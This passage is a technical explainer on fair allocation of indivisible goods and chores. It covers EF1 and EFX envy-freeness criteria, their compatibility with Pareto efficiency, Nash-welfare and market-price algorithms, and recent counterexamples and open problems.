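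EF1 is easy to achieve if waste doesn't matter. Round robin does it for additive values. In 2004 Lipton, Markakis, Mossel and Saberi published a method that works even with complements and substitutes, as long as an extra object never makes a bundle worse. It hands out the objects one at a time, each to an agent whom nobody envies. If every agent is envied, there is a loop of agents in which each envies the next, and each takes the next one's bundle. The method repeats this until there is an agent whom nobody envies. Nobody envied a bundle just before its last object was added, so removing that object would end any envy of the bundle.

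The method can produce a wasteful allocation. In another example from Plaut and Roughgarden, agent 1 values three objects at 3, 2 and 4, and agent 2 values them at 4, 3 and 2. The method may give agent 1 the first object and agent 2 the others, for values of 3 and 5. Giving agent 1 the last object and agent 2 the first two would yield 4 and 7. Improving trades can eliminate EF1, just as they can eliminate envy-freeness, so it is not obvious that EF1 and efficiency are always possible together.

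### Why the largest product works

Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that an allocation that is both EF1 and efficient always exists for any number of agents with additive values. Every allocation with the largest product of the agents' values has both properties.

The allocation is efficient because an improvement would raise some factor of the product and lower none. For EF1, suppose that agent i would still envy agent j no matter which single object in j's bundle it ignored. Among the objects in j's bundle that i wants, let g be the one with the lowest ratio of j's value to i's value. Moving g to i makes j lose as little as possible for each point that i gains.

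Since g has the lowest ratio, it makes up no larger a share of the bundle's value for j than for i:

vⱼ(g) / vⱼ(Aⱼ) ≤ vᵢ(g) / vᵢ(Aⱼ).

Agent i's envy survives ignoring g, so vᵢ(Aⱼ) is greater than vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g), which is agent i's value after the move. Therefore

vⱼ(g) / vⱼ(Aⱼ) < vᵢ(g) / (vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)).

If s is the left side and t is the right side, the move multiplies j's value by 1 − s and i's value by 1/(1 − t). Since s is smaller than t, the product rises, so the original allocation did not have the largest product.

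Whether moving an object from agent 1 to agent 2 raises the product of their utilities depends on the object. Suppose agent 1 holds a, b and c, which it values at 10, 1 and 1, while agent 2 holds d, which it values at 3, and values each of the others at 2. The product is 12 × 3 = 36, and agent 2 would still envy agent 1 after ignoring any one of agent 1's objects. Moving a would lower the product to 2 × 5 = 10. Moving b would raise it to 11 × 5 = 55, because the ratio of agent 1's value to agent 2's is only ½ for b, compared with 5 for a.

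If every allocation gives some agent a value of zero, all the products are zero. The rule then gives a positive value to as many agents as possible and, subject to that, maximises the product of those agents' values. The proof still works, because if an agent with a value of zero envied another whichever single object was removed from the other's bundle, moving one object to the first agent would give both a positive value.

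Spliddit adopted this rule in May 2016. Its earlier method found the strongest fairness criterion that some allocation could satisfy, then chose the allocation with the largest sum of values among those that met it. One user tried the demo with three people who valued five objects at 200 points each, and complained that it gave one person three objects and the others one each. No allocation in this example is envy-free or proportional, and the next criterion guaranteed each person only one object. Every allocation had the same sum of values, so the method could choose the uneven split. The new rule maximizes the product of values, so it gives two people two objects each and the third person one.

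Finding the largest product is NP-hard, but Caragiannis and colleagues solved instances with 50 agents and 150 objects in under 30 seconds. Each agent in these instances divided 1,000 points among the objects.

### Reaching the same result with prices

Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, use an imaginary market instead of the product. They look for an allocation and prices that meet two conditions:

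- Each agent holds only objects that give it the most value per unit of price.
- Each agent's bundle costs at least as much as any other agent's bundle without its most expensive object.

The condition on value per unit of price makes the allocation fractionally efficient, by Negishi's test. Together with the condition on costs, it also implies EF1. If agent i gets r points per unit of price from its own bundle, it gets at most r from any other, so a bundle that costs no more than i's own is worth no more to i.

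The method starts by giving each object to an agent who values it most, at a price equal to that value. It then moves objects towards the agent whose bundle costs least, and raises prices when no suitable object is available. Suppose agent 1 values four objects at 6, 6, 6 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 3, 3, 3 and 4. Agent 1 starts with the first three, which cost 18, and agent 2 with the last, which costs 4. Even with one object removed, agent 1's bundle costs 12, more than agent 2's. Agent 2 gets one point of value per unit of price from its own object but only half a point from agent 1's, so it does not want to buy any of them. Doubling the price of agent 2's object to 8 makes it indifferent. One of agent 1's objects can then move to agent 2, and the bundles cost 12 and 14. Both conditions now hold, and here neither agent envies the other.

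Barman and colleagues used this approach to prove that an EF1 and fractionally efficient allocation always exists for additive values. Their algorithm finds an allocation that is EF1 and efficient, and runs in polynomial time if the values are bounded. Ryoga Mahara's *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Fair and Efficient Allocation* (2024) removes this restriction when the number of agents is fixed.

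### When objects are substitutes

The proof about the largest product relies on an object being worth the same to agent i in j's bundle as in i's own. This can fail when objects are substitutes, because an object from j's bundle may add little to what i already has. Caragiannis and colleagues gave an example with four objects and *subadditive* values in which EF1 and efficiency conflict. Subadditive means that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. They left open the case of *diminishing returns*, in which an object never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it.

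In July 2026 two pairs of researchers settled this case independently. The smaller counterexample is the six-object instance of Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar. One can think of the objects as tools that an agent can use for certain tasks. An agent values a bundle at the number of different tasks, out of seven, that it covers:

| Tool | Tasks for agent 1 | Tasks for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
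| b | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| c | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| d | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| e | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| f | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Only a covers task 1, and only b covers task 2. If one agent holds both a and b, the other covers at most five tasks. If each agent holds one of them, each covers at most six, and if one covers six, the other covers at most five, as checking the few cases shows. So no allocation does better than seven tasks for one agent and five for the other. Only two allocations achieve this, and they are the only efficient ones. One gives a, b, c and f to agent 1 and d and e to agent 2. The other gives a, b, c and e to agent 2 and d and f to agent 1.

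In the allocation that favours agent 1, agent 2 covers five tasks but could cover six with agent 1's bundle, even after any one tool was removed from that bundle. Moving a tool to agent 2 doesn't solve the problem. Tool a covers two tasks, but agent 2 can already do task 5, so agent 2 would gain only one task while agent 1 lost two. The product of the numbers of tasks they cover would fall from 7 × 5 to 5 × 6.

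*When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives an example with two agents and eight objects, three of type A and five of type B. Any four objects are worth nearly as much as all eight, so EF1 requires each agent to get exactly four. But for every even split, there is an uneven split that both agents prefer.

Both examples contain objects that sometimes add nothing to a bundle. Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*, adjusted the eight-object example so that every extra object adds something. These are its only EF1 splits, each with a split that both agents prefer:

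| EF1 split: agent 1 gets | Values | Better split: agent 1 gets | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B | 46, 50 | 1 A, 2 B | 47, 53 |
| 1 A, 3 B | 50, 46 | 5 B | 53, 47 |
| 2 A, 2 B | 50, 46 | 5 B | 53, 47 |
| 3 A, 1 B | 42, 50 | 1 A, 2 B | 47, 53 |

When agent 1 has one A and two B's, it values its own bundle at 47 and agent 2's bundle, even with one object removed, at 50.

Teh also proved that an allocation with both properties always exists for two agents and at most seven objects, when every object adds value. For each agent, the proof takes the most valuable *bad* bundle S, meaning one that would leave the agent envious of the remaining objects T no matter which one of them it ignored. Any bundle that the agent values more than S is therefore safe, including S with any object added and T with any object removed.

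If two safe bundles, one for each agent, don't overlap, the organiser can hand them out and add any leftover objects to either. The resulting allocation is EF1 and stays EF1 through improving trades, because each agent's value stays above that of its S. Otherwise, every safe bundle of agent 1 overlaps every safe bundle of agent 2. Then the two S's must share at least one object, each agent's S must share at least two with the other's T, and the two T's must share at least three. If they shared fewer, adding one object to an S or taking one from a T would produce safe bundles that don't overlap. These minimums add up to eight objects.

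For two agents, the exact thresholds are as follows:

| The agents' values | Always possible with up to | Can fail with |
|---|---|---|
| Both subadditive | 3 objects | 4 |
| One subadditive, one additive | 4 | 5 |
| Both with diminishing returns | 5 | 6 |
| Every object adds something | 7 | 8 |

Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar proved that an EF1 and efficient allocation always exists if only one agent has diminishing returns and all the others have the same additive values. One also exists if all agents have identical values with diminishing returns. Mackenzie and Suzuki show the same when agents agree on each object's worth but differ in which objects they can use together, provided the usable sets have some structure. For example, one person may be able to use only one coat from a bundle, while another can use two. In general, for three agents with diminishing returns, deciding whether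 an EF1 and efficient allocation exists is NP-hard.

### How much to give up when both are impossible

An allocation is α-EF1 if each agent values its own bundle at least α times as much as any other agent's bundle after some object is removed from that other bundle. For any number of agents with diminishing returns, maximizing the product of the agents' values gives an allocation that is both efficient and ½-EF1.

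Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar raised this guarantee to ⅔ for two agents. They list the efficient allocations from the worst for agent 1 to the best. If none were ⅔-EF1, agent 1 would be dissatisfied with the first and agent 2 with the last, so at some point in the list agent 1 would be dissatisfied with one allocation and agent 2 with the next. They recombine these two neighbours into an allocation that gives agent 1 more than the first of them does and agent 2 more than the second does. Some efficient allocation at least as good for both agents as this new one would then lie between the two in the list, which is impossible because they are neighbours. The best possible guarantee for two agents lies between ⅔ and ¾.

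Alternatively, agents can insist on EF1 and accept some waste. In the original eight-object example, whichever EF1 allocation is chosen, another allocation would give both agents at least 4% more. Mackenzie and Suzuki show that with subadditive values, both could gain up to about 41%. This is the worst case for two agents, because there is always an EF1 allocation that no other allocation improves by more than 41% for both.

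### EFX and efficiency

EFX is harder to combine with efficiency, even with additive values. Plaut and Roughgarden found a simple conflict that requires some values to be zero. Agent 1 values three objects at 2, 1 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 2, 0 and 1. Under EFX, whoever gets the first object must get nothing else, because the other agent would otherwise prefer the first object alone to everything it has. The other agent therefore gets both remaining objects, one of which it values at 0 and the first object's owner values at 1. Giving that object to the first object's owner would make the owner better off and the other agent no worse off, but it would violate EFX.

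In Caragiannis and colleagues' original definition of EFX, the ignored object must be one that the envious agent values. Under that definition, this example has an efficient EFX allocation. The two definitions agree when all values are positive.

With positive values, two additive agents can always have both. Scale their values so that their totals are equal, and choose the leximin allocation, which makes the lower of the two values as high as possible. Suppose agent 1 still envied agent 2 after ignoring some object g in agent 2's part. Move g to agent 1's part. Agent 1 now prefers either part to what it had, so let agent 2 choose its favourite and give agent 1 the other. Agent 2 then has at least half of its total, and agent 1, which had less than half, has more than before. The lower value has therefore risen, which contradicts the choice of allocation. In the 5, 3, 1 example above, this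 rule gives a to one agent and the other two objects to the other, whereas maximising the product of the values gives an allocation that is only EF1.

For more agents, the question was open until October 2026, when Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, published this instance:

| | x | y | a | b | c | d | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
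| Agent 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

We can picture the agents at the corners of a square. Neighbours share a favourite among a, b, c and d, and agents at opposite corners agree about x, y, p and q.

In every EFX allocation, x and y must each be their owner's only object. If one agent had both, each of the others would need at least 7 points, or 21 in total, but the other six objects are worth at most 16. If x and y had different owners who each had another object, the remaining two agents would need 7 points each from at most four objects worth at most 3 each. The remaining case is that only one of the two owners, say the owner of y, has another object. The owner of x must then value x more than y, so it is agent 1 or agent 3, say agent 1. The two agents without x or y share at most five objects,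 so one of them has at most two, worth at most 6. That is enough only for agent 3, who must have c and d. The other agent without x or y is then agent 2 or agent 4, who needs 7 points but can get at most 6 from three of a, b, p and q.

So two agents hold x and y alone, and the other two share the remaining six objects. Up to the symmetry of the square, every such allocation gives each agent no more than one of these three does:

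| EFX allocation (agents 1 to 4) | Values | Improvement | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x; y; c, d, p; a, b, q | 7, 7, 8, 6 | x; b, c, q; y, p; a, d | 7, 8, 8, 6 |
| x; y; b, c, d, p; a, q | 7, 7, 9, 5 | a, b, p; y; x, c; d, q | 8, 7, 10, 5 |
| x; b, c, p, q; y; a, d | 7, 9, 6, 6 | a, b, p; y, q; c, d; x | 8, 9, 6, 6 |

None of the improvements is EFX, because each one pairs x or y with a smaller object or leaves an agent with too little. In the top row, agent 4 would value their own share at 6 and y alone at 7.

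Efficiency can conflict with even a slight relaxation of EFX. Mahabadi and colleagues also construct instances with nine objects in which no efficient allocation gives every agent more than about ⅔ of what EFX requires. It is unknown whether efficiency is always compatible with some fixed positive fraction of EFX.

### Where EFX and efficiency are compatible

EFX and efficiency are always compatible if all agents have identical values and every object adds value. They are also compatible if each agent prefers any object to all the objects it ranks lower combined, or if every agent's value for every object is one of the same two positive numbers. In the two-number case, any allocation that maximizes the product of the agents' values is both EFX and efficient.

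Davidiuk, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *EFX and PO Allocation Exists for Two Types of Goods*, prove the same for any number of copies of two types of object, if all values are positive. They order the agents by how much each values the second type relative to the first, and choose a split point. Agents before it get only the first type, those after it get only the second, and the agent at the split point may get both. All such allocations are efficient. Any excess envy runs in one direction along this order when the split is at one end, and in the opposite direction when it is at the other. The algorithm finds where the direction changes and adjusts the allocation there until it is EFX.

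Even with two types, an allocation that is both EFX and fractionally efficient may not exist. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob share two croissants, which both value at 1 each, and two coffees, which Alice values at 10 each and Bob at 9. The only EFX allocation gives each person one croissant and one coffee, worth 11 to Alice and 10 to Bob. But Alice would be just as happy with 1.1 coffees and no croissant, which would leave Bob with 0.9 coffees and both croissants, worth 10.1 to him.

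### Does an EFX allocation always exist?

In Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026), the computer scientist Ioannis Caragiannis calls EFX "the property that we have that is closest to fairness". An EFX allocation always exists for two agents, since one agent can divide the objects as evenly as possible by its own values and let the other choose. Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg and Kurt Mehlhorn proved that such an allocation also exists for three agents with additive values. This remains true if two of the three have arbitrary values and the third has additive values, and *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (2026) covers one agent with arbitrary values and two whose values satisfy a compatibility condition.

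With three agents and arbitrary values, an EFX allocation may not exist. In April 2026, Akrami, Mayorov and colleagues, in *A Counterexample to EFX*, translated the problem into a logical formula. It has a true-or-false variable for each agent and each pair of bundles, stating which bundle the agent prefers, and it requires every allocation to violate EFX for at least one agent. With eight objects, a solver found preferences that satisfy the formula in about 20 hours, and a computer can check the result in seconds. With seven objects, the solver proved in about 30 hours that no such preferences exist, so there is always an EFX allocation. The proof takes up about 30 gigabytes. A later version of the article shows that an EFX allocation may also not exist when values have diminishing returns.

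The following month, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*, found a counterexample that people can check by hand. It also has three agents and eight objects, and the agents have the same value function apart from a renaming of the objects. For subadditive values, they show that no rule can guarantee more than about 0.89 of what EFX requires. Plaut and Roughgarden had shown that a rule can always guarantee half.

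It is still open whether an EFX allocation always exists for four or more agents with additive values, although one always exists for four agents with at most nine objects. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists the search for a counterexample as an open problem. The four-agent instance with x and y is not a counterexample, because it has EFX allocations, though none of them is efficient.

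### Chores

With chores, an envious agent ignores a chore in its own bundle instead of an object in another agent's. An allocation is EF1 if every envious agent has a chore it could ignore to end its envy, and EFX if its envy would end no matter which of its chores it ignored.

Maximising the product of the agents' utilities has no direct counterpart for chores. Minimising the product of their burdens would favour giving one agent nothing to do, since the product is then zero however unfairly the others share the work. Mahara nevertheless proved that an EF1 and fractionally efficient allocation exists for any number of agents with additive costs, as Teh and Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar report.

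Without additive costs, EF1 and efficiency can be incompatible. Suppose two people have several errands to run in the same town. One lives far away, so the trip costs them the same however many errands they do, while the other counts each errand separately. If the distant person goes, efficiency requires them to do everything. One person therefore always has all the errands, and ignoring one errand does not end that person's envy. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar use this example to show that no approximation of EF1 can be guaranteed alongside efficiency either.

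An EFX allocation of chores may not exist even when costs are additive, although fully envy-free allocations are likely in large random instances. *EFX for Additive Chores* (He and Tao, 2026) constructs an instance with no EFX allocation for each number of agents from four up. These instances need only three different costs, three types of chore and two types of agent. An EFX allocation always exists if there are only two types of chore or if all agents are alike.

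He and Tao prove that four agents always have an EFX allocation when there are only two different costs, both positive. But for every number of agents from four up, they give an instance with two costs in which all EFX allocations are wasteful. With three agents or fewer, EFX and efficiency are compatible for such costs.

If every cost is 0 or 1, EFX and fractional efficiency are always compatible, even for agents with unequal entitlements. *Revisiting EFX and fPO Allocations for Binary Chores* (2026) shows that this can fail for other pairs of costs when entitlements differ. Its counterexample has six chores and three agents who should bear 6/24, 11/24 and 7/24 of the work.
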